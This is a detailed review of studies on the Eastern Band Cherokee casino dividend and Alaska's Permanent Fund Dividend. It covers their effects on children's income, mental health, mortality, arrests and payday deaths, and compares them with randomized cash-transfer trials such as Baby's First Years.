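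Bullinger, Packham and Raissian estimated that an extra $1,000 made a child in Alaska about a tenth less likely to be the subject of a report to child protective services by age three, a drop of 2 percentage points. This fits the family stress model, though more money can also prevent neglect directly, for example by paying for heating or a babysitter. In *Universal Cash Transfers Reduce Childhood Obesity Rates*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found that an extra $1,000 lowered obesity among three-year-olds by as much as 4.5 percentage points, or more than a fifth, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a small sum.

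The Eastern Band results on weight are mixed. In a 2013 paper on obesity in young adulthood, Akee and colleagues found that the dividend's effect depended on the family's initial income. Obesity fell most among children from better-off households, while the poorest children, who gained the most schooling, fared worse on weight. Extra money lets a family buy healthier food, but it also lets a family that was short of food buy more of everything.

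### Income in adulthood

Casino jobs can tempt teenagers to leave school. *Study: Gaming employment contributes to Indian drop-out rates* (2010), from Indianz.com, reports census research that found lower high-school graduation among young American Indians where a casino had opened. Among those aged 20 to 24, the rate was 9.6 percentage points lower for men and 11.5 percent lower for women. The researchers concluded that good job prospects had led young people to drop out.

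In their 2008 draft, Akee and colleagues object that less educated workers probably moved to reservations for the new jobs, which would lower the local graduation rate even if no local teenager left school early. Thompson (2019) points out in *Tribal Gaming and Educational Outcomes in the Next Generation* that most evaluations of tribal gaming measure effects while the casino is opening and hiring. Children who grow up with the casino might be affected differently, but researchers have to wait until those children are adults to find out.

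In the preliminary tax-record study of many tribes, Akee and colleagues identified the children of the adults they were following and looked at those children's incomes as adults. They counted a child as exposed if a casino or dividend arrived before the child turned 18, and compared exposed children with children born in the same year in places that had neither by that age.

The results are in log points, a way of expressing proportional differences. Small values are close to percentages, but larger ones need converting, and a rise of 0.33 log points is about 39 percent. For American Indian children, the estimates combine like this:

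casino without a dividend = 0.044 − 0.259 = −0.215, or about 19 percent lower income

casino with a dividend = −0.215 − 0.006 + 0.327 = +0.106, or about 11 percent higher income

The first number in the casino line and the −0.006 apply to children of every race, while −0.259 and +0.327 are the additional effects for American Indians. A casino alone was therefore associated with lower adult incomes for American Indian children, and a dividend more than offset the loss. Non-Indian neighbours' children showed no clear effect from either. When the analysis included only American Indians, the casino effect (−0.082) and the dividend effect (+0.209) were both smaller, but the pattern was the same.

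The employment results do not show that dividends made these children more successful workers. The researchers counted people as working if they had any wages, contract income or self-employment income on file. The estimated extra effect of a dividend on American Indians' chance of working was −1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −5 to +3.

A simpler explanation is that the adults were receiving dividends themselves. The income measure comes from tax returns and includes taxable payments from the tribe. Children who grow up in a tribe that pays a dividend usually become adult members of that tribe, so their tax returns may show a higher income even if they earn the same wages as everyone else.

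By a rough calculation, tribal payments could account for the entire effect. American Indian children exposed to a casino had an average income of $19,320 as adults. A 39 percent increase on that is about $7,500, and the smaller estimate, from American Indians alone, implies about $4,500. The Eastern Band paid each member just over $7,000 in 2012. Other tribes' payments range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, so it is unknown how much of the difference they explain. Separate results for wages would help settle the question. Until they exist, the +0.33 is best read as a gain in income rather than earning power.

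This also changes how to interpret the "offset". A dividend may have prevented harm the casino would otherwise have done to children's prospects, or the harm may have remained while the tribe's payments made up the lost income. Both would look the same on a tax return, but they are different outcomes for a child.

*Child Mental Health, Family Circumstance, and Long-Term Success* (Akee, Copeland and Simeonova, 2024), another study of the Eastern Band, partly avoids this problem by comparing age groups within a single tribe, where all adult members receive the same dividend. It found that people with more years of payments in childhood were better off economically at around age 30, and that emotional problems in adolescence were much less likely to persist into adulthood among recipients than among their neighbours. But the youngest group also had more trust money at 18, and a lump sum at that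 age could pay for college, a car or a deposit on a house. Some of their advantage at 30 may come from this money rather than from growing up in a better-off home.

### The recipients' own children

Some of the Eastern Band children who grew up with dividends now have children in school. In *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024) linked birth records to third-grade test scores for about 4,300 children in three North Carolina counties, 740 of whom had American Indian mothers. Children whose mothers had lived with ten years of payments before turning 18 scored 0.25 of a standard deviation higher in maths and 0.28 higher in reading than otherwise expected. The researchers equate this to about half a year of extra learning.

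The gap narrowed where the mother had been younger in 1996 because non-Indian children's scores were lower there, while American Indian children's scores held up better. This does not mean that American Indian children's scores rose. The estimate is based on the assumption that, without the dividend, their scores would have fallen as much as their neighbours' did.

That assumption is questionable because the mothers with the most exposure to the payments all had children young. A mother with ten years of childhood payments was about eight in 1996, so for her child to have reached third grade by 2017, the last year of the data, she must have given birth by about age 21. In the sample, 45 percent of births among the neighbours were to women under 25, compared with 64 percent among American Indian women. The neighbours who had children early may have been unusually disadvantaged, which would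 lower their children's scores and narrow the gap even if the dividend had no effect.

Bruckner and colleagues adjusted for the mother's age, education, marital status and smoking. The estimates fell by roughly a fifth but remained statistically significant. The adjustment doesn't fully answer the objection, because it assumes that having a child at 19 means the same thing in both communities. The result is encouraging, but a better test will be possible when the children of older mothers reach third grade.

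The evidence from birth records is less consistent. In *Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes*, Bustos, Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 6,805 births in the same counties, including 1,647 to American Indian mothers. Each additional year of childhood payments was associated with having children 0.15 years later, or a year and a half later over ten years of payments. It was also associated with a body mass index (weight relative to height) 0.42 points lower before pregnancy. Over ten years that would be more than four points, a very large difference, and the estimate is based only on births since 2011, when hospitals began recording the mother's weight.

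The delay in having children may partly reflect the data ending in 2018, when the youngest women in the sample were only 30. Any later births are missing. The neighbours had more of their children after 30 (21 percent of births, against 15 percent for American Indian women), so the cut-off lowers their average age at childbirth more. The youngest American Indian women would therefore appear to have delayed motherhood relative to their neighbours even if they had not.

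Babies whose mothers had more years of payments were lighter, by about 10 grams per year, though the estimate is just short of statistical significance. In Alaska the dividend made babies heavier, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. American Indian babies in these counties were already heavier than average, and very large babies have a higher risk of later obesity and diabetes. Bustos and colleagues found signs that fewer babies were unusually small or large for their stage of pregnancy, and both changes would be improvements. They found no relationship between payments and premature birth or smoking during pregnancy.

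## Does a dividend improve mental and physical health?

Three papers from the Great Smoky Mountains Study follow the children's mental health, one into adolescence, one to age 21 and one to age 30. Each found better mental health among at least some of the people whose families received payments, but the papers differ on which problems improved and who benefited.

### Leaving poverty

Poor people have more mental illness than others, and researchers have long disputed why. The stress of poverty may make people ill (social causation), or people prone to mental illness may earn less and become poor (social selection). Costello, Compton and colleagues used the dividend to test these theories in *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (2003), because the payments raised families' incomes regardless of the parents' mental health. If poverty causes symptoms, children's symptoms should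 ease when the money lifts their families out of poverty.

The researchers compared children's symptoms in the four years before the casino opened and the four years after. In that time 14 percent of families left poverty, 53 percent stayed poor and 32 percent were never poor. Before the casino opened, children whose families later left poverty averaged 4.28 symptoms, close to the 4.38 among those who stayed poor and well above the 2.75 among those who were never poor. Afterwards the first group's average fell to 2.90, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of research on such payments. Symptoms stayed high among children who remained poor. Duke Health's *Relief of Poverty Linked to Improvement in Some Childhood Psychiatric Symptoms* (2003) reported that children who had never been poor did not improve with the extra income.

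This is good evidence for social causation, but it does not isolate the dividend's effect, since families that stayed poor could receive it too. For example, a $3,500 dividend lifts a family on $14,000 above a poverty line of $16,000, but not a family on $9,000. Crossing the line has no special effect in itself, though the families that crossed it may have become able to pay their regular bills.

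Children outside the tribe whose families left poverty in the same years improved similarly without a dividend. This suggests that escaping poverty helps however it happens. But as Costello points out, the abilities that helped those parents raise their incomes could also have helped them deal with their children's behaviour.

The labels may also be misleading. Bustos and colleagues cite a fall in the tribe's poverty rate from almost 60 percent to under 25 percent in five years, which implies far more than 14 percent of families left poverty. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of poverty, and some families in the "stayed poor" group may have been much better off than before.

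### Why behaviour improved more than mood

In the 2003 results, the improvement was limited to symptoms of conduct disorder (such as breaking rules and violating other people's rights) and oppositional defiant disorder (such as tantrums and constant arguing). Anxiety and depression did not change.

Parental supervision is one possible reason for the gains. Parents normally supervise children less as the children get older, but supervision declined less in families that left poverty than in those that stayed poor. According to Duke Health, parents did not cut their working hours but felt less pressed for time. Closer supervision can keep a child out of fights, but it may do little to ease a child's worries. *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of this kind of research, also attributes the gains to closer supervision and more time with parents.

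Results were similar in Family Rewards, a randomized programme in New York City that paid poor families an average of $8,700 over three years for meeting goals in education, health and work. According to the *Annual Research Review*, teenagers in the programme were less aggressive and used less alcohol and marijuana than the comparison group, but were no less anxious or depressed.

The American Indian children also had more room to improve in behaviour. Before the casino opened, they had more conduct symptoms than their neighbours (an average of 0.46 against 0.35) and fewer depressive symptoms (0.65 against 0.78).

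The dividend may still have reduced children's anxiety. Akee and colleagues later studied the same children and found that emotional symptoms fell more than behavioural ones. The findings may differ because Akee and colleagues compared eligible children with neighbours who received nothing, whereas the 2003 analysis compared families that left poverty with families that didn't. If the dividend eased worry in every eligible family, including those still below the poverty line, the 2003 comparison would miss the effect.

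### Fewer disorders at 21

By 2006 the researchers had interviewed 1,185 of the participants as young adults. *Association of Family Income Supplements in Adolescence* (Costello, Erkanli and colleagues, 2010) found that 30.2 percent of American Indians had a psychiatric disorder, a category that included drug and alcohol problems, compared with 36.0 percent of their neighbours. The difference was mainly in alcohol and cannabis abuse or dependence. There was no reliable difference in emotional disorders, behavioural disorders, smoking or other drugs.

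The reported odds ratio is 0.46, meaning that American Indians had less than half the comparison group's odds of a disorder. The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.77, so much of the apparent effect comes from adjustment for age, sex, time in the family home and the number of American Indian parents. The last adjustment is hard to separate from the group difference itself, because almost no one in the comparison group has an American Indian parent.

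Comparing age groups within the tribe avoids that problem. Among American Indians, 31.4 percent of the youngest group had a disorder, compared with 41.7 percent of the middle group and 41.3 percent of the oldest. The youngest group had the most years of payments at home, so its lower rate supports an effect of the dividend. But the middle group had two more years of payments than the oldest and about the same rate. Each group had about 100 people, so the ten-point gap amounts to roughly ten people. The overall rate of 30.2 percent is lower than the rate in any of the three groups, which is impossible if all the figures use the same definitions and weights, so they are best treated as approximate.

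Costello and colleagues also report that money received in adulthood had no effect on adult disorders. This finding would matter for a new universal payment, since most of its first recipients would already be adults. But all enrolled adults received the same dividend, so there was little variation the study could use to detect an effect.

### Large differences at 25 and 30

Copeland and colleagues analysed interviews with 1,266 participants, including 320 American Indians, at ages 25 and 30. They found large differences in anxiety and depression, although there had been no effect on either in the two earlier papers. The difference in anxiety was the largest of all.

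The relative risks in the table compare American Indians with their neighbours after adjusting for differences that existed before the casino. A value of 0.33 means about a third as many symptoms. The last column gives the estimated ratio for each extra year of payments in childhood.

| Outcome in adulthood | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Ratio per year of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
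| Anxiety symptoms | 0.33 | 0.25–0.44 | 0.78 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.51 | 0.42–0.62 | 0.87 |
| Cannabis symptoms | 0.47 | 0.27–0.82 | 0.84 |
| Alcohol symptoms | 0.97 | 0.52–1.81 | 1.01 |
| Poor physical health | 0.66 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.93 |
| Problems in social relationships | 1.04 | 0.88–1.21 | 1.03 |

The result for alcohol is too imprecise to show that the dividend had no effect, since the interval ranges from a halving of symptoms to a large increase. The interval for social relationships is narrower and makes a large improvement unlikely.

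Copeland and colleagues suggest that the benefits change with age because people's problems do, from defiance in childhood to drinking and drugs around 20, and anxiety and depression later. This is plausible, but the pattern was not predicted in advance. The measures also changed from the number of people with a diagnosable disorder in the 2010 paper to a count of symptoms in the 2022 paper, which can detect milder differences.

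The anxiety result is surprisingly large. The *Annual Research Review* found that most American cash programmes had small effects on young people's mental health, whereas recipients here have two-thirds fewer symptoms. The averages suggest that the gap came mostly from rising anxiety among the recipients' neighbours. American Indians went from an average of 0.89 anxiety symptoms as children, before the casino, to 0.58 as adults, while their neighbours went from 0.98 to 1.94. Depression symptoms rose in both groups, from 0.65 to 0.76 among American Indians and from 0.78 to 1.57 among their neighbours.

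Much of the gap seems to have opened because the neighbours got worse, though these changes are approximate because the adult interviews differed from the childhood ones. The dividend may have protected its recipients from a general rise in distress. But the results would look the same if the rise in despair elsewhere in Appalachia had affected the neighbours more for other reasons.

### Does a larger dose help more?

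To test whether the money was responsible, Copeland and colleagues used their dose score of 0 to 12 (years of childhood payments times the number of American Indian parents at home). Each extra point went with a ratio of 0.85 for anxiety symptoms:

- two years with one enrolled parent: 2 points, or 0.85² = 0.72 of the symptoms expected with no payments
- six years with two enrolled parents: 12 points, or 0.85¹² = 0.14

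This steady decline is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it would normally be, because nearly everyone with a score of zero is outside the tribe. The exceptions are about 15 American Indians who had no American Indian parent at home. The dose analysis therefore partly repeats the comparison between American Indians and their neighbours.

The American Indian participants had an average of about four years of payments. Four years at the estimated ratio of 0.78 per year gives 0.78⁴ = 0.37, close to the overall ratio of 0.33. But a model that assumes a steady decline would produce nearly the same estimate if extra years made no difference and every American Indian participant had a third of the neighbours' symptoms, because it would spread that single gap over the years. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ratio per year whether six years of payments were better than two. To find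 out, they have to compare American Indians with one another, as in the 2010 analysis.

### Less poverty or more money?

In the 2003 results, the benefit appeared only in children whose families left poverty, while the adult results cover all American Indian participants, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Copeland and colleagues adjusted for childhood disadvantage but, in their main results, did not report separate effects for people who had been poor and people who had not, so an average benefit could come mostly from those who had been poor.

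It is hard to see how the gap could come entirely from people who had been poor, though. Suppose that a third of the American Indian group were never poor and gained nothing, and that without the dividend everyone in the group would have had the same number of symptoms. For the group's anxiety symptoms to fall by two-thirds, the rest of the group's symptoms would have to fall almost to zero. Either people who had not been poor also benefited, or something besides the dividend contributed to the gap.

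If money helps by ending poverty, a universal payment of $3,500 a year would do a lot for a family that cannot cover its rent and almost nothing for the mental health of a well-paid accountant. If a steady, guaranteed income reduces worry at any income level, the accountant might benefit too.

The 2003 paper found no gain among children who had never been poor, but Akee and colleagues found improvements in emotional and behavioural symptoms among children who had not been poor just before the casino. Most of these children were still not well off, since the average American Indian household in the sample had an income under $23,000 a year. The Eastern Band results therefore provide little evidence about giving money to people who are already comfortable.

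Nationwide data from Finland give more reason for doubt. Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues (2021), in *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, studied more than 650,000 people and compared siblings to remove the influence of much that a family's children share. They found no causal link between family income in childhood and later psychiatric disorders. But income differences between siblings' childhoods may be smaller or more temporary than the increase from a permanent dividend, and Finland's welfare state may already prevent much of the hardship that the dividend relieved in North Carolina.

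### Health surveys of adults

Researchers have less evidence on people who were already adults when payments began. *The Income and Health Effects of Tribal Casino Gaming on American Indians* (Wolfe, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2012) used telephone surveys of 24,079 American Indians from 1988 to 2003. The surveys did not record tribal membership, so the researchers assumed people belonged to whichever tribe had land in their county.

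One study estimated that a casino raised household income by $1,750, or 5.3 percent. With this extra income, smoking fell by an estimated 9.6 percent, from a rate of about 36 percent, and heavy drinking by 5.2 percent. Obesity, high blood pressure and diabetes each fell by around 3 percent, and people reported about half a day less anxiety per month.

This method works only if casinos affect health solely by raising household income. Wolfe and colleagues make that assumption, yet they also suggest that tribal clinics, nutrition programmes and health workers may explain some of the improvement. In their data, smoking fell by about 2 percentage points for each $1,000 of income attributed to a casino, about 15 times the 0.13-point difference associated with each $1,000 of reported income. Errors in the income data could explain some of that gap, but casinos probably also affected health in other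 ways. The study does not separate tribes that paid dividends from those that kept the money for services.

The results also differ in rural areas, where the researchers could identify tribal membership more reliably and casinos raised incomes by more ($2,792). There, obesity fell by about 5 percent and diabetes by about 13 percent, but smoking did not change detectably. Days of poor mental health rose by 14 percent, so the apparent improvement in adults' mental health is not dependable.

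### Deaths among older and disabled people

An early study of casinos and mortality could not separate the effect of dividends from that of economic growth either. *The Social and Economic Impact of Native American Casinos* (Evans and Topoleski, 2002) reported that deaths fell by 2 percent in counties that had had a casino for four or more years. Jobs in those counties also increased, mostly for people who were not American Indian.

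Akee and Simeonova's Medicare study followed people living on or near reservations from 1999 to 2018 and estimated the effects of casinos and dividends separately. The table shows how much higher the yearly death rate was for American Indians than for other residents of the same sex. The figures are approximate readings from a chart in *Mortality Effects of Casinos on Native Americans* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

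| | No casino | Casino, no dividend | Casino and dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15% higher | 7.5% higher | 5.5% higher |
| Women | 12.5% higher | 11% higher | 2% higher |

Most of the improvement came with the casino for men and with the dividend for women. Akee and Simeonova suggest that men may have benefited from jobs. For American Indian women, the dividend lowered the yearly death rate by a further 9 percent, which the researchers equate to about five more weeks of life. This is a net effect, because yearly rates also include any short-lived rise in deaths just after payments arrive.

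The estimate for women is statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 percent. The casino effect for men (7.4 percent) is significant only by a looser standard. The evidence that men and women responded differently is weaker still, because the gaps between their estimates are small compared with the margins of error. Among Medicare enrollees under 65, who qualify through disability, neither casinos nor dividends had a clear effect.

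An earlier version of the study raises further doubts. *Extra Income, Health and Mortality* (Akee and Simeonova, 2022) used a larger sample that included neighbouring postal areas. In an analysis that did not separate out dividends, having a casino was associated with about 4 percent higher mortality among American Indian women relative to other women. If dividends reduced these women's mortality as much as the later version suggests, this combined estimate should have shown a fall. The 2022 version also found that dividends helped younger American Indians most, but the later one found no clear benefit under 65. The results depend heavily on which areas the researchers include, so the Medicare data offer only tentative evidence that dividends lengthen lives.

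## Does a dividend reduce crime, and what happens on payment days?

A steady income and a sudden payment can have opposite effects. A family that expects a dividend every year may have calmer parents, teenagers who stay in school and less reason to steal. But when the money arrives, some people drive further or drink more than usual. A dividend could therefore reduce crime over a whole childhood and still cause harm on a few days each year.

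### Arrests among Eastern Band teenagers

The best-known crime result, usually quoted as a 22 percent lower chance of committing a minor crime at ages 16 and 17, comes from the same 2010 paper as the extra year of schooling. Akee and colleagues used court records from all of North Carolina, including arrests on the reservation, and compared the youngest children in the study with the oldest, as they had for education. They classed disorderly conduct, trespassing and shoplifting as minor; simple assault, felony larceny and drug offences as moderate; and sexual assault, armed robbery and assault with a deadly weapon as violent.

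In the 2008 draft, the 22 percent is a fall of 22 percentage points for each American Indian parent, and it covers arrests of every kind. That exact figure is hard to believe, because only 10 percent of children with an American Indian parent had an arrest at those ages, compared with 14 percent of their neighbours. The draft's estimates roughly imply an arrest rate of about 24 percent for the oldest American Indian group but only about 2 percent for the youngest. Each group had around 100 people, so a few more or fewer arrests would change the estimate a lot. The fall of almost 7 points in self-reported drug dealing has the same problem, because children reported dealing only 6 percent of the time.

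The results by type of offence cover all arrests up to age 21. Arrests for minor offences fell by 18 percentage points per American Indian parent, and boys were also arrested less for moderate ones. Arrests for violent crime did not change detectably, but only 4 percent of children with an American Indian parent had been arrested for it by that age, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

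It is unclear which children benefited most. At 16 and 17, arrests fell among boys and among children from previously poor families, but did not change significantly among girls or children from families that had not been poor. Minor offences up to age 21, however, fell more clearly among children from families that had not been poor. Payments to fathers, but not to mothers, were associated with fewer minor offences, the reverse of the result for schooling.

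Akee and colleagues found no effect on arrests at ages 18 to 21. They suggest parents had less control over their children by then. Another possible reason is that members of every age group could now collect their own dividends. The trust rule may also explain part of the earlier drop in arrests, since it gave 16-year-olds a reason to stay in school, where they had fewer chances to shoplift.

Once payments began, fathers in eligible households were about half as likely as similar fathers without payments to have been arrested since the previous interview. The trust rule cannot explain this difference among parents, which fits the other signs that home life became more stable.

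### Crime around casinos

Casinos may raise crime even if dividends reduce it. *The Social and Economic Impact of Native American Casinos* reports that violent crime, car theft, larceny and bankruptcies were 10 percent higher in counties with a tribal casino four years after it opened.

This is compatible with the Eastern Band result. The county figures include crimes by and against visitors, and a casino attracts many people with cash and cars, so theft could rise even if no resident behaved differently. The study also does not separate tribes that pay dividends from those that don't. In North Carolina, both the eligible children and their neighbours lived near the new casino, so comparing them removes any increase in crime that affected both groups equally. Total crime matters to a county deciding whether to allow a casino, but the increase is weak evidence about the effects of a dividend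 from an investment fund.

### Police reports in Anchorage

Alaska provides better evidence about the payment itself. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Reimer and Guettabi, 2019) uses daily police records from Anchorage, where about 40 percent of Alaskans live. Incidents involving alcohol or drugs rose by 14 percent the day after the dividend and were 10 percent higher over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 percent, and violent crime did not change. The fall in property crime was also measured over the month after the payment, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *New research shows some kinds of crime rise after Alaska PFDs* (2019).

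The records run from 2000 to 2016 and include incidents that officers came across themselves as well as emergency calls. An earlier draft by Watson and colleagues gives averages of roughly 40 substance-related incidents and 34 property crimes a day. Applying the final percentages to these averages gives:

extra substance incidents = 0.10 × 40 × 28 days = about 112

fewer property crimes = 0.08 × 34 × 28 days = about 76

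Each change is less than 1 percent of the year's total for that kind of incident. Watson and colleagues estimate that the additional crime costs a very small fraction of the money paid out, and conclude that fear of crime is a weak argument against a universal payment.

More police on the streets could also produce more reports of drunkenness. The researchers checked for this by looking at traffic stops and parking tickets, which did not rise after the payment. Complaints about noise and parties did not rise either, so the researchers suggest that people were going out rather than drinking at home. In the draft, they estimate that the first-day rise was slightly larger than the one on July 4 and about half as large as the one at New Year.

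People may have less need to steal when they have just received money, which could explain the fall in property crime. The fall did not depend on the size of the dividend, but substance incidents rose with larger dividends. In the draft, an extra $100 million in payments (about 14 percent more than average) was associated with about one more substance incident a day during the first week. Larger payments were also associated with more violence on the first day, but not over the first weekend or the full week, so the first-day result may be due to chance.

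Like other timing studies, the Anchorage study cannot show whether the dividend makes Alaskans more or less likely to commit crimes overall. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) found a fall in reports of child maltreatment in Alaska, which is some evidence of a benefit beyond the payment period, but most crime is very different from child neglect.

### Deaths after the money arrives

The most worrying evidence comes from *Positive income shocks and accidental deaths among Cherokee Indians* (2011), which counted accidental deaths in the Eastern Band in each month from 1990 to 2006. In months with large casino payments, the risk of accidental death was 2.62 times the expected level (95 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 4.47). The study adjusted for the time of year and included several years before the payments began, so ordinary summer driving and Christmas drinking are unlikely to explain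 the whole rise. Interviews and surveys pointed to more car travel and more use of unhealthy products.

If the risk of accidental death is 2.62 times as high in the two payment months and unchanged in the other ten, accidental deaths would be about 27 percent higher over the year (2 × 1.62 = 3.24 extra months' worth, divided by 12). The true figure could be much lower or higher, because a tribe of about 13,500 people has few accidental deaths in any month.

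*The short-term mortality consequences of income receipt* (Evans and Moore, 2011) found that deaths rose after several other kinds of payment. The strongest test used the tax rebates the US government sent over ten weeks in 2001. The second-to-last digit of a person's Social Security number determined which week their cheque was sent, so the timing was effectively random. Deaths among people aged 25 to 64 rose by 2.7 percent in the week their group's cheques went out.

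Evans and Moore compared deaths in Alaska with deaths in the rest of the country from 2000 to 2006. In the state's three largest urban areas, deaths rose by 13 percent in the week of the dividend, or about four additional deaths a year, though the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The statewide estimate was 9 percent and less certain.

Some of these people may have been so ill that they would have died soon anyway. In the rebate data, deaths fell in the third week by nearly as much as they had risen in the first. Statewide deaths in Alaska followed a similar pattern, but in the urban areas the later fall only partly offset the rise. The Alaskan figures for later weeks are hard to interpret because about a quarter of recipients in 2001–2005 got paper cheques mailed a week after the first direct deposits, as Watson and colleagues point out.

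A newer study, *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* (Steedle, Pickett and colleagues, 2026), found no rise in deaths or serious injuries after dividend payments. It covered every death in Alaska from 2009 to 2019 and every injury serious enough for the state's trauma registry, and used the 30 days before each dividend to predict the numbers for the days after it. Neither deaths nor injuries exceeded the predicted range in the following week or month. The first week's results were similar for urban areas and for deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide.

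This is good evidence against a large spike, because the same method detected increases on New Year's Day and July 4. It is less able to rule out a rise as small as the 9 percent Evans and Moore estimated. About 11 Alaskans died on a typical day, so a 9 percent rise would be about one extra death. Even averaged over 11 years, the count for a single day could easily vary by that much by chance. The dividend probably doesn't make October dangerous for Alaskans in general, but a small increase in deaths remains possible.

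The difference from the Eastern Band is harder to explain. Payment size is not an obvious reason, at least for the early years. In the late 1990s, each of the tribe's two yearly payments was about 8 percent of an average eligible household's previous income, and an average Alaskan dividend for a family of four was 8.5 percent of the state's median household income. But the tribe's payments had grown considerably by 2006, and its members live in a rural area where more travel may mean more time on mountain roads. The result may also be exaggerated because it is based on a small number of deaths.

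### Why a payment can be dangerous

Alcohol and drugs are only part of the explanation. Evans and Moore attributed 8 percent of deaths in their Alaskan and rebate data to substance abuse, and excluding those deaths barely changed the results. They argue that people become more active when they have money. Someone who has just been paid may drive to a shopping centre, eat a heavy meal or repair the roof, and each carries a small risk of an accident or a heart attack. In support of this, deaths from heart attacks and traffic accidents among older people rose after Social Security payments, but cancer deaths did not.

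Among older people, the pattern seems to come more from running out of money before payday than from splurging afterward. Deaths fell below normal in the last few days before a Social Security payment and returned to normal once it arrived. Payday may therefore look dangerous partly because it is compared with days when people stayed home because they could not afford to go out.

### Would smaller payments be safer?

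A common suggestion is to pay a dividend monthly instead of once or twice a year. Whether this helps depends on how harm changes with the size of a payment:

harm per year = number of payments × harm from each payment

Suppose a single payment of $1,200 leads to 12 extra incidents in a town. Splitting it into twelve payments of $100 reduces the total only if each smaller payment causes fewer than one incident on average. That could happen if $1,200 pays for a week of heavy drinking while $100 mostly goes on groceries. But if every payday causes some incidents whatever the amount, twelve paydays could cause more than one does. Evans and Moore could not tell which is true, because payments within each group they studied varied too little in size.

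The US military paid wages twice a month. Evans and Moore found that in counties with many military personnel, deaths among people aged 17 to 29 rose by about 10 percent after the mid-month payday. After the payday at the start of the month, deaths rose by less than 2 percent, about the same as in other counties. The researchers suspect that rent and car payments used up most of the first cheque, leaving more of the second to spend freely. If so, paying people just before their bills are due may matter more than paying them often.

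Alaska issues food stamps monthly, and recipients cannot legally spend them on alcohol. In the draft of the Anchorage study, a 1 percent increase in food stamp payments was associated with a 0.17 percent rise in substance incidents over the following week, compared with 0.05 percent for the dividend. Food stamps may free up other money for alcohol. Recipients are much poorer than the average Alaskan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of paying monthly, but it shows that small monthly sums can produce a payday effect.

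Staggering payments, so that different people are paid on different days, would spread the work of police and hospitals more evenly. It might also prevent some trouble if people drink more when their friends have just been paid too. It would not remove the risk to each recipient. The 2001 rebates were staggered over ten weeks, and deaths still rose. Social Security began staggering payments for people who enrolled after April 1997, and deaths in that group were 1 percent higher in the week after payment than in the week before.

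The Eastern Band's changes to its payments could provide a better test. Since 2023, members have been able to take part of their dividend as a monthly advance, so researchers could check whether accidental deaths in June and December have fallen. However, members choose whether to take the advance, and those who do may already handle money differently.

### Large sums at 18

The largest single payments go to some of the youngest recipients. Bruckner and colleagues put the average Eastern Band dividend at about $5,000 a year since 1996. At that rate, a child enrolled from birth would have about $90,000 in trust at 18, before tax and investment returns. Evans and Moore's results suggest that young adults react more strongly to payday than older people, which makes 18 a risky age to receive so much.

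The arrest records show no clear sign of harm among the first teenagers to be paid. At ages 18 and 19, the youngest group's arrest rate was an estimated 7 percentage points lower than the oldest group's for each American Indian parent, with a margin of error from 21 points lower to 7 points higher. But these teenagers had only about six years of payments saved, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the much larger balances held for children born after the casino opened.

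The tribe later switched to instalments, which limit how much a member can lose through one bad decision and give someone who wastes the first payment a chance to do better with the next. The 2026 rules also let members wait much longer, but a member can still withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a year, many times the size of any Alaskan dividend.

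## Why do randomized cash trials often find smaller effects?

The Eastern Band studies compare members of one tribe with their neighbours, and the two groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the money. A randomized trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets paid. If the groups are large, they start out alike, so a later difference is probably due to the payment. Such trials have become common in the United States. *Right on Time* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots over the past decade, although not all had a randomized comparison group. Two large trials that studied children closely found little of the improvement that researchers had seen in the Eastern Band.

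### Baby's First Years

In 2018 and 2019, researchers approached mothers in 12 maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul within two days of the birth. They enrolled 1,000 women whose household income had been below the federal poverty line the year before. They randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20, on a debit card, to spend however they liked. The researchers first promised 40 months of payments and later extended them to 76, ending in September 2025. The larger payment equaled 18 percent of the average mother's income, according to *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025). The Eastern Band's dividend had added about 15 percent to household income.

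The first widely noticed result was about babies' brains. In *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity*, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2022) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 435 one-year-olds. Fast brain waves normally get stronger as children grow, and some studies link stronger fast waves to better language and thinking. These waves were 0.17 to 0.26 standard deviations stronger in the $333 group, depending on the frequency. But testing many outcomes will sometimes turn up a difference by luck, and after the team corrected for the number of tests, none of the main differences was statistically significant. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (2026) found no effect at age 4 on the measures the researchers had publicly chosen in advance, though an exploratory analysis found a difference in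 one frequency band.

Noble and colleagues collected data on 891 of the children at age 4 and reported seven outcomes: vocabulary, executive function (such as switching between rules), behaviour and emotions, brain activity, spatial reasoning, early reading skills and developmental diagnoses. They found no statistically significant difference in any outcome. They had predicted the direction of the difference for six outcomes, but only two differed in the predicted direction.

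The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect the size of the Eastern Band estimate for behavioural symptoms, 0.23 standard deviations. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which implies about a 90 percent chance of detecting one of 0.23. More families took part at age 4 in the $333 group (95 percent) than in the other group (88 percent), but adjusting for this did not change the results.

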